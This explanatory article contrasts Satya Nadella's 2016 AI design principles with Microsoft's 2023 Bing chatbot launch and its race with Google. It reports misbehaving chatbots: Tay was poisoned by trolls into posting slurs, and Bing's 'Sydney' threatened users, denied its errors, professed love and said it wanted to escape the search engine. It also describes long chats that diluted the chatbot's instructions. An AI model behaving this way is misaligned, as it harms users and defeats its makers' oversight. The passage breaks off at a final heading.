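# Satya Nadella on AI: the 2016 design principles and the 2023 race with Google

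## The 2016 essay and the principles it set out

In June 2016 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay that proposed principles for designing artificial intelligence and called on the industry to work together on it. In February 2023 he launched an AI-powered version of the Bing search engine, said a race was starting, and told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". He may have changed his mind or his priorities in between, or held both positions throughout.

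Nadella trained as a computer scientist and became Microsoft's chief executive in February 2014. "AI is going to happen; it's technology that's inevitable," he told the publisher Tim O'Reilly at a conference in 2015, according to O'Reilly's *Intelligent agents, augmented reality, and the future of productivity* (2016). He saw it as an open question how to keep a human in the loop, so that a person checks or decides before the AI's output takes effect. Microsoft at the time offered an assistant, Cortana, and sold image and speech recognition to other developers as services. The journalist Alan Boyle (2016), in *Microsoft’s CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, compared the company's new energy about AI with Bill Gates's turn to the internet in the mid-1990s.

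On 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit released Tay, an experimental chatbot, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay talked with people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Trolls soon got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. Peter Lee, the head of research, apologised and wrote that Tay would return "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Nadella's principles, which followed three months later, set no comparable condition for releasing an AI system.

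### What Nadella argued

Nadella's essay "The Partnership of the Future" appeared in Slate on 28 June 2016 as part of Future Tense, a project Slate shares with Arizona State University and New America. Nadella wanted to move readers away from stories of computers beating people at chess and Go. He wrote that humans and machines would work together and could take on disease, ignorance and poverty. In a passage that MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* reproduced, he said people would bring creativity, empathy and insight, while machines would reason over large amounts of data and find patterns quickly.

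He then turned to the argument over whether AI is good or evil, which he thought unproductive. He preferred to debate "the values instilled in the people and institutions creating this technology". He quoted the journalist John Markoff, who had written in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the way to answer hard questions about control is to understand the values of the people building the systems. *Satya Nadella*, Coppock's report for the site OnMSFT, quoted this part of the essay at length. Nadella was proposing a demanding standard for the head of a technology company, because if the builders' values are what matters, then how Microsoft behaves when it has something to sell is part of the evidence.

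Later readers would hold one line of the essay against Nadella: "Now is the time for greater coordination and collaboration on A.I." ASU News' *In the news* (2016) described the essay as a proposal for a fuller set of rules to govern AI. Nadella's closing supports that reading, since he said the most critical next step was to agree on "an ethical and empathic framework" for AI's design. But just before calling for collaboration, he wrote that beating disease and poverty would take a bold approach that went beyond "incremental improvements to current technology". So he wanted collaboration at least partly to speed up progress. He did not propose that companies coordinate to slow down or suggest that Microsoft would stop competing.

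Nadella recalled reading Gates's "Internet Tidal Wave" memo in the spring of 1995 and wrote that a new wave was coming, "an A.I. tidal wave". Gates had written that memo to make the internet Microsoft's top priority, and he named Netscape in it as a new competitor. Nadella mentioned only its foresight about connectivity, hardware, software development and commerce. Microsoft sells platforms, and Nadella described AI as a new one, a "third run time" to follow the operating system and the applications that run on it. It was already clear from the essay in 2016 that he regarded AI as a commercial shift on the scale of the internet, and that he raised the question of design principles because he expected a shift that large.

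### The six principles

Nadella offered his list as goals for the industry and society to debate. He explained each goal in a few sentences at most and gave no test for whether a product met it, so the discussion of products below is partly inference.

Nadella wrote that AI must be designed to assist humanity. He gave the example of collaborative robots that take over dangerous work such as mining, and added that more autonomous machines must still respect human autonomy. A mining robot easily meets this principle. A product that gives advice or makes choices for people would have to leave the decision with them, and one that steered users into habits they did not want would violate the principle, however popular it became.

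Nadella wrote that AI must be transparent. He asked for "intelligible machines" as well as intelligent ones, and said people should understand how the technology "sees and analyzes the world". In practice, a company would have to tell users what information its product has about them and which rules the product follows, and explain why it gave a particular result. Explaining a result is difficult with neural networks, because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers.

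The third principle is that AI must "maximize efficiencies without destroying the dignity of people". Nadella wanted broader and more diverse participation in design, and wrote that "the tech industry should not dictate the values and virtues of this future". This principle limits the industry's own authority more directly than the other five. To follow it, a company would have to consult people outside it, including those whose work the product changes, early enough for their answers to alter the design.

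The privacy principle requires "sophisticated protections that secure personal and group information in ways that earn trust". Including group information matters because a system can reveal something damaging about a neighbourhood or a minority without naming anyone in it. The maker would therefore have to limit what the system can infer, as well as encrypt individual records.

Algorithmic accountability was Nadella's phrase for designing AI "so that humans can undo unintended harm". This requires a record of what the product did, a way for people to notice harm, and a means of reversing the decision or shutting the system off. The principle suits cases like a wrongly refused loan, where a person can look at the file and change the outcome. It suits Tay less well, because Microsoft could delete the posts and withdraw the bot, but people had already read what it wrote. Nadella added that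 designers must prepare for "the expected and the unexpected", which might imply testing before release, though he did not say so.

The last principle is that AI must guard against bias, through representative research that keeps "the wrong heuristics" from being used to discriminate. For a face recognition service, this would mean training on a broad range of faces and measuring the error rate for each group separately, because a low average error rate can hide a high one for a minority group.

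Several of these principles depend on one another. The Verge's article on the essay explained how they connect in the case of bias: engineers try to keep prejudice out of a system, outsiders need to understand the system well enough to look for any that remains, and someone must then be able to undo the damage. If a company neglected transparency, preventing bias and undoing its harm would both be much harder.

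Nadella also listed what humans will need in a society with AI: empathy, education, creativity, and judgment and accountability. Boyle counted these as four further "musts", which gave him the "10 laws" in his headline. Digital Trends' *Microsoft CEO’s 10 Laws for AI (and humans, too)* described them as skills for future workers and as abilities that machines could not fully match.

None of the six principles deals with the speed of release. They set no minimum for testing before public release and give no guidance on what a company should do when a competitor is about to move first. A firm could sincerely adopt all six and still hurry, provided it believed its product met them in time. Racing a competitor would therefore not by itself show that Nadella later broke his own rules.

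The essay gives slightly more attention to loss of control. Nadella mentioned HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of how people imagine AI, then moved on to the values of designers. His principle of algorithmic accountability comes closest to the subject, but it assumes that humans can still undo what AI does. He was a little more direct in conversation at the Aspen Ideas Festival the day after the essay appeared, where he said that AI's creators needed guidelines, including "the ability to take back control", according to Huddleston and Murray (2016) in *CEO Daily*. He also predicted "massive displacement" of workers and said that society would have to provide constant retraining because the change would come faster than earlier industrial revolutions.

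### The first critics, and Nadella's answers

MIT Technology Review responded within a day. Its writer called Nadella's concerns "noble and rational" but said technology leaders should have raised them earlier, because the harms he assigned to the future were already happening. Studies from the US Federal Trade Commission had found signs of racial and economic bias in targeted advertising. In Wisconsin, people were fighting over the secrecy of a system that predicted whether criminals would reoffend and that courts used in setting jail terms. On the day of the article, the American Civil Liberties Union sued the US government on behalf of researchers who wanted to look for racial discrimination in online job and housing advertisements. Federal hacking law and the websites' terms of use restricted such research. The writer suggested starting with the "dumb" software that already surrounds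 us.

This is a good objection. Principles for future machines require little of a company today, but if the same principles had applied to software already on the market, outsiders could have checked whether the company followed them.

Gizmodo Australia criticized the wording. Google engineers had published a paper on AI safety earlier that month that discussed problems such as avoiding negative side effects, with examples involving a cleaning robot. By comparison, Gizmodo's writer thought Nadella's list looked like jargon that meant little more than "try not to hurt people". This is a little unfair to the bias principle, which even Gizmodo's writer found clear, but the principles do generally lack detail. The Verge's writer also found them vague but was more forgiving, reasoning that the vagueness reflected how messy it is to build systems that affect people's lives.

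In September, Quartz asked Nadella what concrete steps Microsoft had taken since the essay. He replied that the first was to lay out principles inside the company and make developers conscious of them, much as Microsoft had done with user interface design. He wanted people to ask what any product augments and whether Microsoft had trained it in a way the company could answer for, but he did not want to "keep a score card".

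The principles include no measures, which is understandable because good interface design is partly a matter of taste and engineers tend to meet a checklist and stop there. But without measures, nobody, including Nadella, can tell whether a given product meets the principles or how it compares with last year's.

He was more specific about bias. If Microsoft's image recognition turned out to be biased, because of missing data or the way engineers had set up the network, the company had to answer for it as it does for bugs. "If somebody finds something that is wrong, we'll retrain it," he said. This partly answers MIT Technology Review's objection, since it covers products already on sale. But it means fixing bias after release, and it relies on somebody finding the fault. The researchers in the ACLU lawsuit were arguing that the law and the companies' own terms prevented them from finding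 such faults. Nadella also set a limit on Microsoft's role, saying the company could not know every way customers would use its services and would not act as their "censors".

Nadella said he learned from Tay to build AI that can withstand attack. Users had fed the bot poisoned material, which he called a "corpus attack" and compared to flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. He defended the launch as a research project, unlike a release of Windows 10, but admitted that in public "there is no distinction between a prototype and a released product". He also wondered what quality assurance means for such a system, and whether a company should launch on a restricted body of text first and watch what happens. He came close to discussing how to release a chatbot in these remarks, but not in the essay.

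In the same interview, Nadella said that generating language was a problem for artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn and understand across all of human knowledge, and that chatbot makers should take "baby steps" first. He said a system should detect when its confidence was low and hand over to a person, as a virtual assistant does when it passes a caller to a customer service agent. At the time, he thought fluent chatbots were a long way off.

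Nadella again credited Tay at the London launch of his 2017 book *Hit Refresh*. He said the episode had "really influenced our design principles" and that Microsoft was working on how to test AI and make sure it "does not lose control", as Shepherd reported in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*.

### From an essay to company rules

Microsoft revised the list in January 2018. *The Future Computed*, which it published that year, gives six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. The company says these descend from a set it created in 2016, and claims in *Our approach to responsible AI* to have "led the industry" with that earlier set.

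Microsoft's current principles resemble those of 2016, with some losses. Fairness replaces guarding against bias, and privacy and transparency remain. "Assist humanity" has no obvious successor. Inclusivity keeps the idea of engaging more people but drops the sentence about the tech industry not dictating values. Accountability meant in 2016 that humans should be able to undo harm. Microsoft now words it as "People should be accountable for AI systems", which makes people responsible for harm without saying whether anyone can reverse it, though a design question printed below that line concerns how oversight can keep humans "in control". Reliability and safety is new, and it bears most directly on whether a product is ready to ship.

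Nadella later mentioned an internal ethics committee in a speech that ITPro's *Satya Nadella* covered. In 2019 Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI and wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal document that turns the principles into requirements for product teams. A separate ethics and society team, which Microsoft cut in early 2023, also worked to apply the principles to products. The second version of the Standard, from 2022, was in place when Nadella launched the new Bing in 2023 and cited the company's AI principles. Microsoft did not formalise specific requirements for generative AI, which produces text and images, until that year, according to the history in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

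The office works mainly by reviewing products before release. A product goes to its Sensitive Uses programme if someone could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that affects a person's legal status or life opportunities, causes serious physical or psychological injury, or restricts human rights. The programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same twelve months, staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, which sits above the office.

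Microsoft now publishes something like the score card that Nadella did not want in 2016, but it measures activity. The number of reviews shows that staff looked at a great many products, but not how often a review delayed or stopped a release.

Over the past year Microsoft rebuilt the Standard. The new version separates the company's duties when it develops AI from its duties when it deploys somebody else's, and sets different requirements for models, for the platforms that developers build on, and for finished applications. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when a system acts on a user's behalf, and Microsoft can update these as the technology changes. Microsoft explains in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that organisations must be able to watch their systems and intervene, "not just assess them before deployment". The 2026 rules and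 tools in effect return to the aim of undoing unintended harm, now as an engineering problem. They include verifiable identities for AI agents, human approval before irreversible actions, and reliable ways to shut a system down.

The 2026 edition also addresses topics that the 2016 principles did not. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy applies to chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and boundaries that help people avoid emotional entanglement. The Frontier Governance Framework, the company's policy for its most capable models, now covers loss of control. Microsoft first published the framework in February 2025 and updated it in early 2026. Microsoft says the update does "not reflect shifts in operational policy", so it is better read as a disclosure of existing practice than as a new restraint.

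Microsoft has kept its 2018 principles, which it calls the "north star" of its approach. In September 2026 its AI division opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its own models, titled *Humanist AI in practice*. This at least resembles the wider engagement Nadella had asked for ten years earlier.

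## The February 2023 launch and the remark about Google

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, grew out of a conversation in the summer of 2018. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* that he and Nadella spoke for a few minutes at a conference and agreed to look for a way to work together. Nadella then asked Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to lead the talks.

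### The 2019 email

On 12 June 2019 Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email with the subject "Thoughts on OpenAI". The email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, according to *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024). Scott admitted he had dismissed the game-playing programs of OpenAI and Google's AI labs as stunts, but he changed his mind when the labs used the same infrastructure for language.

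Microsoft needed about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It had Google's design to work from, but its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott could see the results in search, where Google had just gained 10 percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. He wrote that he had become "very, very worried" and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

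Nadella replied the same day and copied Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. "Very good email that explains, why I want us to do this," he wrote, in the exhibit *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019). Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

Worry about Google predates the new Bing by more than three years, and it already included search. Scott expressed the worry in the email, but Nadella endorsed it and had evidently wanted the deal before he read the email. Most of the four pages remain blacked out, so the email does not show whether the two men also discussed safety.

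### What Microsoft launched

Nadella first saw the model that would run the new Bing in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. He told Bloomberg, in an interview that TechCentral republished, that he tested it by asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the Urdu in English letters. ChatGPT's success may have sped up the launch, but he already had search in mind.

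*Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) reports that Google was by then on a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google still held around 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%, according to the analytics firm Statcounter. On desktop computers in the United States, Google's share was 84% and Microsoft's was less than 10% (Fortune, 2023). In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, worth $10 billion according to Bove.

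Microsoft presented the new Bing at its headquarters in Redmond on 7 February. Bing searched the web for material on the user's question, and a large language model then wrote an answer from the results, with links to the pages. The search gave the model information from after 2021, when its training data apparently ended. Users could also ask follow-up questions. Microsoft (2023) used the name Prometheus for the techniques that joined the model to the search engine, and said the model was more powerful than ChatGPT. Its suggested uses included planning a trip and working out whether a particular IKEA sofa would fit in a particular car.

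The links partly provided the transparency Nadella had asked for in 2016, since a reader could open the sources and check the answer, but they did not guarantee that the answer matched the sources. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, tried the new Bing within a day and found that it had attributed an entire paragraph to him that he never wrote.

Microsoft opened the product as a limited desktop preview with a waiting list and said it would expand the preview to millions of people in the coming weeks.

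### The launch speech

"It's a new day in search," Nadella told the reporters in the room. "The race starts today." Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* gives this wording, while GeekWire and Stratechery have "a race" instead of "the race". In Stratechery's longer version, he added that Microsoft would move fast and wanted to bring out new things every day.

Nadella had talked about the principles a few minutes earlier, before turning to search and the race. TechRadar's live account, *Microsoft ChatGPT event recap* (2023), reports that he described a demonstration he had seen in Mumbai, in which an OpenAI model helped a farmer get access to a government programme. He said Microsoft now had to scale the technology with an understanding that "we can't break things". He referred to the company's 2016 AI principles and said Microsoft put "a premium on human agency" when new models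 arrived.

In what he said, Nadella announced a race without dropping the 2016 principles. A company can move fast without breaking things as long as its products are ready in time. He did not say whether speed or the principles would take priority if the products were not ready, and the 2016 essay had also left that question open.

In both interviews, Nadella was describing a race for search users. He told CBS it was a race in "the largest software category", and he told Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal that he was excited for users "to have a choice finally" (quoted in Gruber, 2023). One company had gone almost unchallenged in search for two decades. A race for search users is much more ordinary than a race to build the most capable AI, but the two were hard to separate in practice. Microsoft was using a model stronger than the one behind ChatGPT to compete for search users, and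 Scott's email had been about who could train larger models.

### The Verge interview

A few hours after the presentation, Nadella spoke with Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, for the podcast Decoder. The Verge published the transcript as *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*.

Patel observed that Microsoft and Google had been at peace for a while after a period of open antipathy, and had recently worked together on Android devices and on Microsoft's office software for Chromebooks. He asked whether competing directly with Google's most important product would change the relationship. Nadella first said he had "the greatest of admirations" for Google and a lot of respect for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and his team. He said he just wanted Microsoft to innovate, and that he had been working at this for 20 years and waiting for such a day. He had run engineering for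 Bing while Microsoft was building it in the 2000s. He then called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" and hoped that Microsoft's innovation would make it "want to come out and show that they can dance", adding, "And I want people to know that we made them dance".

Nadella's full answer is friendlier than the one line that was widely quoted. He sounds like a long-time underdog enjoying a good day, and his description of Google as a gorilla explains why he talked about making it dance. But he still hoped that Google would respond with products of its own, and he wanted Microsoft to get the credit for provoking it. Google had until then been cautious about releasing chatbots, and the day before the launch it had announced one, Bard, for a small group of "trusted testers". Nadella did not urge Google to cut corners, but he also did not consider that a company under that sort of pressure might do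 so, or bring up the coordination he had called for in 2016.

He did bring up the principles, and earlier in the same conversation. Patel asked how Microsoft could be sure its products inherited its values when an outside company built the model. Nadella answered that OpenAI cared about safety and that Microsoft had had its own principles "since 2016" and had worked since then on building them into its engineering. He went on to describe several safeguards:

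- **Humans in the loop.** Microsoft preferred to design the human in, so that human judgment would help train the model.
- **Grounding in search.** Bing tied the model's answers to search results, and Microsoft could also shape them through the "meta prompt", instructions that the company adds to whatever the user types.
- **Training data.** Microsoft had done "a lot of work" on the quality and origin of the data.
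- **Filters.** Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, looked for harmful or biased content while the system was running, and Microsoft could take down what they caught.

This list is much more concrete than anything in the 2016 essay, and it covers the product from its data to its output. But it includes only measures Microsoft had taken, without figures for how well any of them worked. Nadella also did not explain how Microsoft's work on training data applied to a model that OpenAI had trained, which was close to the main point of Patel's question.

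The meaning of "humans in the loop" had also changed. In 2015 and 2016 Nadella had talked about a system that hands over to a person when it is unsure, but here he meant people whose feedback shapes the model before anyone uses it. Once the new Bing was answering questions, only the user was in a position to check an answer, and the user had asked because they did not know it.

### The economics of search share

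Patel put Microsoft's search business at about $11 billion a year, and Nadella replied, "Something like that." GeekWire reported a little over $12 billion for search and news advertising together, or roughly 5% of Microsoft's revenue. Google's search and related services brought in more than $162 billion in 2022, over 57% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

The same day, Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was a $2 billion opportunity. Phil Ockenden, finance chief for Windows, devices and search, gave the figure, according to the transcript of Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), although Fortune credited it to Hood. Companies spent over $500 billion on digital advertising in 2022, about 40% of it on search, which makes a search market of some $200 billion. A $2 billion shift from Google to Microsoft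 would have increased Microsoft's $11 billion business by about 18% and reduced Google's search revenue by a little over 1%.

The cost of answering queries was a bigger threat to Google than to Microsoft. On the investor call, a Morgan Stanley analyst noted that Altman had spoken of a couple of cents per query and that the world makes 10 billion queries a day. At two cents each, running the model on every search would have cost Google, with 93% of queries, about $68 billion a year, more than 40% of its search revenue. It would have cost Microsoft, whose Bing had 3%, about $2.2 billion, close to the revenue it hoped to gain from one extra point of search share. These are upper limits, because most searches do not need a chatbot and Hood expected the cost per query to fall. Still, they help explain Nadella's prediction, in The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google’s search dominance with AI-powered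 Bing* (2023), that the gross margin of search, which is the revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, "is going to drop forever".

Patel raised the same difficulties about Microsoft's own business. The new technology needed more computing, OpenAI was involved as a partner, and the price of search ads might change. "It's so wonderful," Nadella replied. He said Microsoft was starting with the smallest share of the largest software category, so every day would bring "incremental gross margin", while somebody else had to protect all of its users and margin. He made the same point to Stern, saying all he needed was "a few more users".

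The argument depends on people switching to Bing. If Bing's existing users moved from ordinary searches to long chats, Microsoft would pay more to serve the same people. Ockenden acknowledged the higher cost per user and said that total gross margin would grow "as usage grows". It was still a reasonable bet because Microsoft, unlike Google, could afford to lose money on search for a while.

Its small share of search also gave Microsoft less to lose by experimenting. Patel asked whether Microsoft could take legal and regulatory risks over publishers' content that a dominant company could not. "That's not how I come at it," Nadella said, and talked about making search better. Hood was more forthcoming with investors, though about the pace of new features rather than legal risk. She said being a smaller player "does allow us to continue to innovate at a great pace" and to experiment and learn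 with users. Bad answers would lose Microsoft less business than they would lose Google, but they would do just as much harm to a person who relied on them. Microsoft therefore had a weaker commercial incentive to wait and had to rely more on its principles for restraint.

Nadella also argued that competition would benefit the public. He told Patel that if several search engines shared the market more evenly, publishers would get traffic from more than one source and advertisers would get better prices. With one company holding 93% of the market, he was probably right. But this is a reason for Microsoft to compete in search, and it would have applied equally to a launch six months later.

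### What he told other audiences that week

Jon Fortt of CNBC asked Nadella how long it would take to dethrone Google. According to the transcript Fortt published as *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important Work*, Nadella replied that his priority was "not about dethroning anybody" and that he wanted to rethink what search was for. A few sentences later he said that he had to earn only "one user at a time" in added margin and had never felt so "liberated". He was more polite about Google in this interview than on Decoder, but he described the same strategy.

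His account of jobs varied more. He told Fortt that displacement was "harsh, hard" and that society would need retraining and wage support, much as he had said at Aspen in 2016. On CBS, which reached a more general audience, he stressed more satisfying work and "net new jobs". Asked whether AI was leading to a better or bleaker future, he answered, "It's utopia," as Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft’s CEO says A.I. could help humanity create a ‘utopia’*.

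The CBS interview also contains Nadella's most direct statement about losing control of AI. It took place before the announcement, according to CBS News' *Microsoft CEO says AI will create more jobs*. In the fuller account, CBS News' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on challenging Google with the help of AI*, he said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and that the way to deal with it was "to make sure it never runs away". To do that, he said, companies should first use powerful models where humans "unambiguously, unquestionably, are in charge", and consider other uses once the models were safer and easier to explain.

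This added to the 2016 principles an order in which to deploy AI. By that standard, a search assistant looks like a sensible first product, because it drafts and suggests while a person decides what to do. Nadella made this case when he told CBS that somebody has to read, edit and approve what the model writes. The standard works less well for a chatbot that converses with millions of people, since a conversation can affect someone before they have approved anything, as Tay's insults did.

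Nadella also argued for releasing the product early. In the Associated Press report on the launch (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*), he said it was important to develop AI "with human preferences and societal norms", and that "you're not going to do that in a lab". He said much the same to CBS, adding that Microsoft wanted "all the safety" but needed the product "out there in the real world".

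This argument has some merit, because testers inside a company cannot anticipate everything that millions of people will type. In 2016 Nadella had written that the tech industry should not dictate the values of the future, and letting the public's reactions shape the model is one way to act on that. But people who try a free search engine have not agreed to help set its norms, and the same argument would justify releasing any unfinished product, since a company can always learn something from its users. Nadella had also seen with Tay what some users choose to teach a chatbot. Afterwards he wondered about launching the next one on a restricted body of text, but Microsoft let the new Bing's model draw on the open web and initially limited the number of users.

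Nadella told CBS that Microsoft would have "many, many mechanisms to ensure that nothing biased, nothing harmful gets generated". In 2016 he had promised only to retrain a system when somebody found a fault. The new Bing was at times slow and inaccurate during its demonstration for CBS News. When CBS asked to try some of the mechanisms, a Microsoft executive declined, saying it was "probably not the best thing" to do on that version.

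## How critics read the change, and how the new Bing measured up

Within days of the launch, Kelsey Piper opened her article for the news site Vox, *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023), with Nadella's line about the race. She noted how often people in AI were now using the word "race". Google and the Chinese search company Baidu were racing to compete with OpenAI and Microsoft, and Meta was racing to keep up. Piper worried that safety could become an afterthought as these companies competed for the market.

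### Why a race could make AI less safe

Piper argued that technology markets often have a single winner, and gave Google's dominance of search as her example. In such a market, a company that releases a flawed product first may do better than one that releases a sound product six months later. Any delay that testing causes hurts the company, while the public gets much of the benefit. Each company therefore has a reason to test less, even if its executives are careful and all the companies would prefer that everyone tested more.

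Some evidence for this appeared the month before the launch, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report based on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. ChatGPT's popularity was creating pressure inside both companies to move faster. Meta employees had shared memos urging the company to speed up its AI approval process, and Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms. So Nadella did not start the race he announced, but Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which had, and he welcomed a contest that was already putting pressure on other companies' safety reviews.

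The argument explains Google's behaviour better than Microsoft's. Google had nearly the whole market to lose, while Microsoft, as Nadella had said, needed only "a few more users". If Microsoft had waited until the summer, it might have lost its lead over Google's Bard, but it could still have won those users later. Nadella's hurry therefore looks more like a choice than something the market forced on him.

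Later in 2023 Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, described competition across the AI industry as "a race to the bottom". She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them. Unlike Piper, whose headline was about catastrophe, West wanted people to focus on harms that were already present. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, credited Microsoft with starting the race and thought it seemed to be working out well for the company.

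### Sydney

ThePrint reported that when a user asked the new Bing for a news article about the Super Bowl "that just happened", the chatbot gave details of the previous year's game. A GeekWire reporter with access to the preview found that it could draw complex inferences and do research on its own initiative, but that it also made basic mistakes and denied them. Other users posted screenshots of long chats in which its replies were angry, obsessive and even threatening.

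The best-known conversation was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. The chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also told him he was not happily married. The exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune.

Microsoft's main explanation was the length of the chats. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president who worked on Bing, said that very long sessions could confuse the model, according to Fortune (2023). Such a model takes the whole conversation as input each time it writes a reply. As a chat grows, Microsoft's instructions make up a smaller share of that input relative to the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. If a user keeps pushing the conversation in a strange direction, the replies tend to become strange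 too.

Digital Trends noted that Microsoft also said people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which the company called a new use for chat. It is hard to accept that this was new to Microsoft, because entertaining people in conversation was all that Tay did. In the same period, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the new Bing a "thumbs-up", though that figure probably reflects ordinary searches more than long conversations.

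On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described the five-turn limit as a way to keep the chatbot "from going off the rails". Five turns are enough for most searches but too few for a conversation like Roose's, which lasted two hours. On 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 per day.

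Microsoft executives defended the early release as the only way to find such problems. Kevin Scott told Roose they would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, told Axios that "you have to get it out and test it with people". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, later quoted Mehdi's remark as an example of what was wrong with the industry. The centre preferred that companies keep products in the lab until they had fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, that is too strict, because nobody can show in advance that a chatbot is safe in every conversation. But a company can test with real people and still act on what it finds before it expands to a larger group.

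Microsoft had already tested a chatbot publicly. Windows Central found that users in India were talking to "Sidney" in November 2022 and that some had complained about it. According to Fortune, when one user there threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Scott may have been right about the lab, but Microsoft's public test had shown much the same behaviour about three months before the launch.

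Microsoft responded, Semafor reported, that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that used earlier models and that the company had begun testing in India in 2020. If so, the complaints concerned older technology, and Microsoft had some reason to expect a better model to behave better. The complaints were still a warning about how a chatbot inside a search engine might treat people who argued with it.

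OpenAI warned Microsoft more directly about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before Microsoft put the early model into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* summarised. Microsoft may have considered the warning and decided that search results and filters would be enough, but by the second week they clearly were not.

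### Pressure inside the company

In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team, as part of cuts that affected 10,000 employees. They wrote that the team, which applied the company's AI principles to its products, had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven, they reported.

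Platformer also obtained a recording of a meeting held after that reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that pressure from Scott and Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones after them, to customers "at a very high speed". He gave this as the reason for moving much of the team elsewhere.

This is the most direct evidence that Nadella's wish for speed affected the staff who applied the principles. It is second-hand, because Montgomery was describing what his superiors wanted, and he had an unpopular decision to defend. The reorganisation was in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the pressure cannot have been a response to ChatGPT's success or to Google's reaction to it.

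Microsoft replied that it was increasing its overall investment in responsible AI, and it still had the Office of Responsible AI. It also praised the team's "trailblazing work" in a statement that Rappler quoted. A former employee said that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies," and the team would show them how, or write rules where none existed. Fortune (2023) said it was easy to see the layoffs as "the removal of bothersome friction". Seven people could not have reviewed all of Microsoft's AI products, so the practical loss was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. But the principles were too vague to apply without help, and Microsoft dismissed people whose job was to give that help just as it was adding OpenAI's models to its main products.

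Some employees at both companies had objected before the chatbots' release. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today, describes documents that ethicists and other Microsoft staff wrote around May 2022. They warned that Microsoft's planned chatbot might help people spread false claims through Facebook groups, weaken critical thinking and undermine "the factual foundation of modern society". In March 2023, two employees who reviewed Google's AI products tried to stop the release of the company's chatbot because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Both companies released their chatbots anyway, Google about six weeks after Microsoft.

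The Google half of this report is the stronger evidence for Piper's argument. Google's reviewers objected while the company was trying to catch up with Microsoft, and Google overrode them, which is how she predicts a company in a race will behave. The Microsoft documents are harder to judge because they concern slow effects on society, which no test before release could have settled and a few weeks of Bing could neither confirm nor refute.

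In an April paper on responsible AI in the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) explained that parts of the metaprompt, the standing instructions that guide the chatbot, help to align its behaviour with the company's AI principles. This is a concrete answer to the complaint that nobody had applied the principles, but it does not address the complaint about speed. Long chats had also already shown how easily the chatbot could depart from those instructions.

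### The test in India

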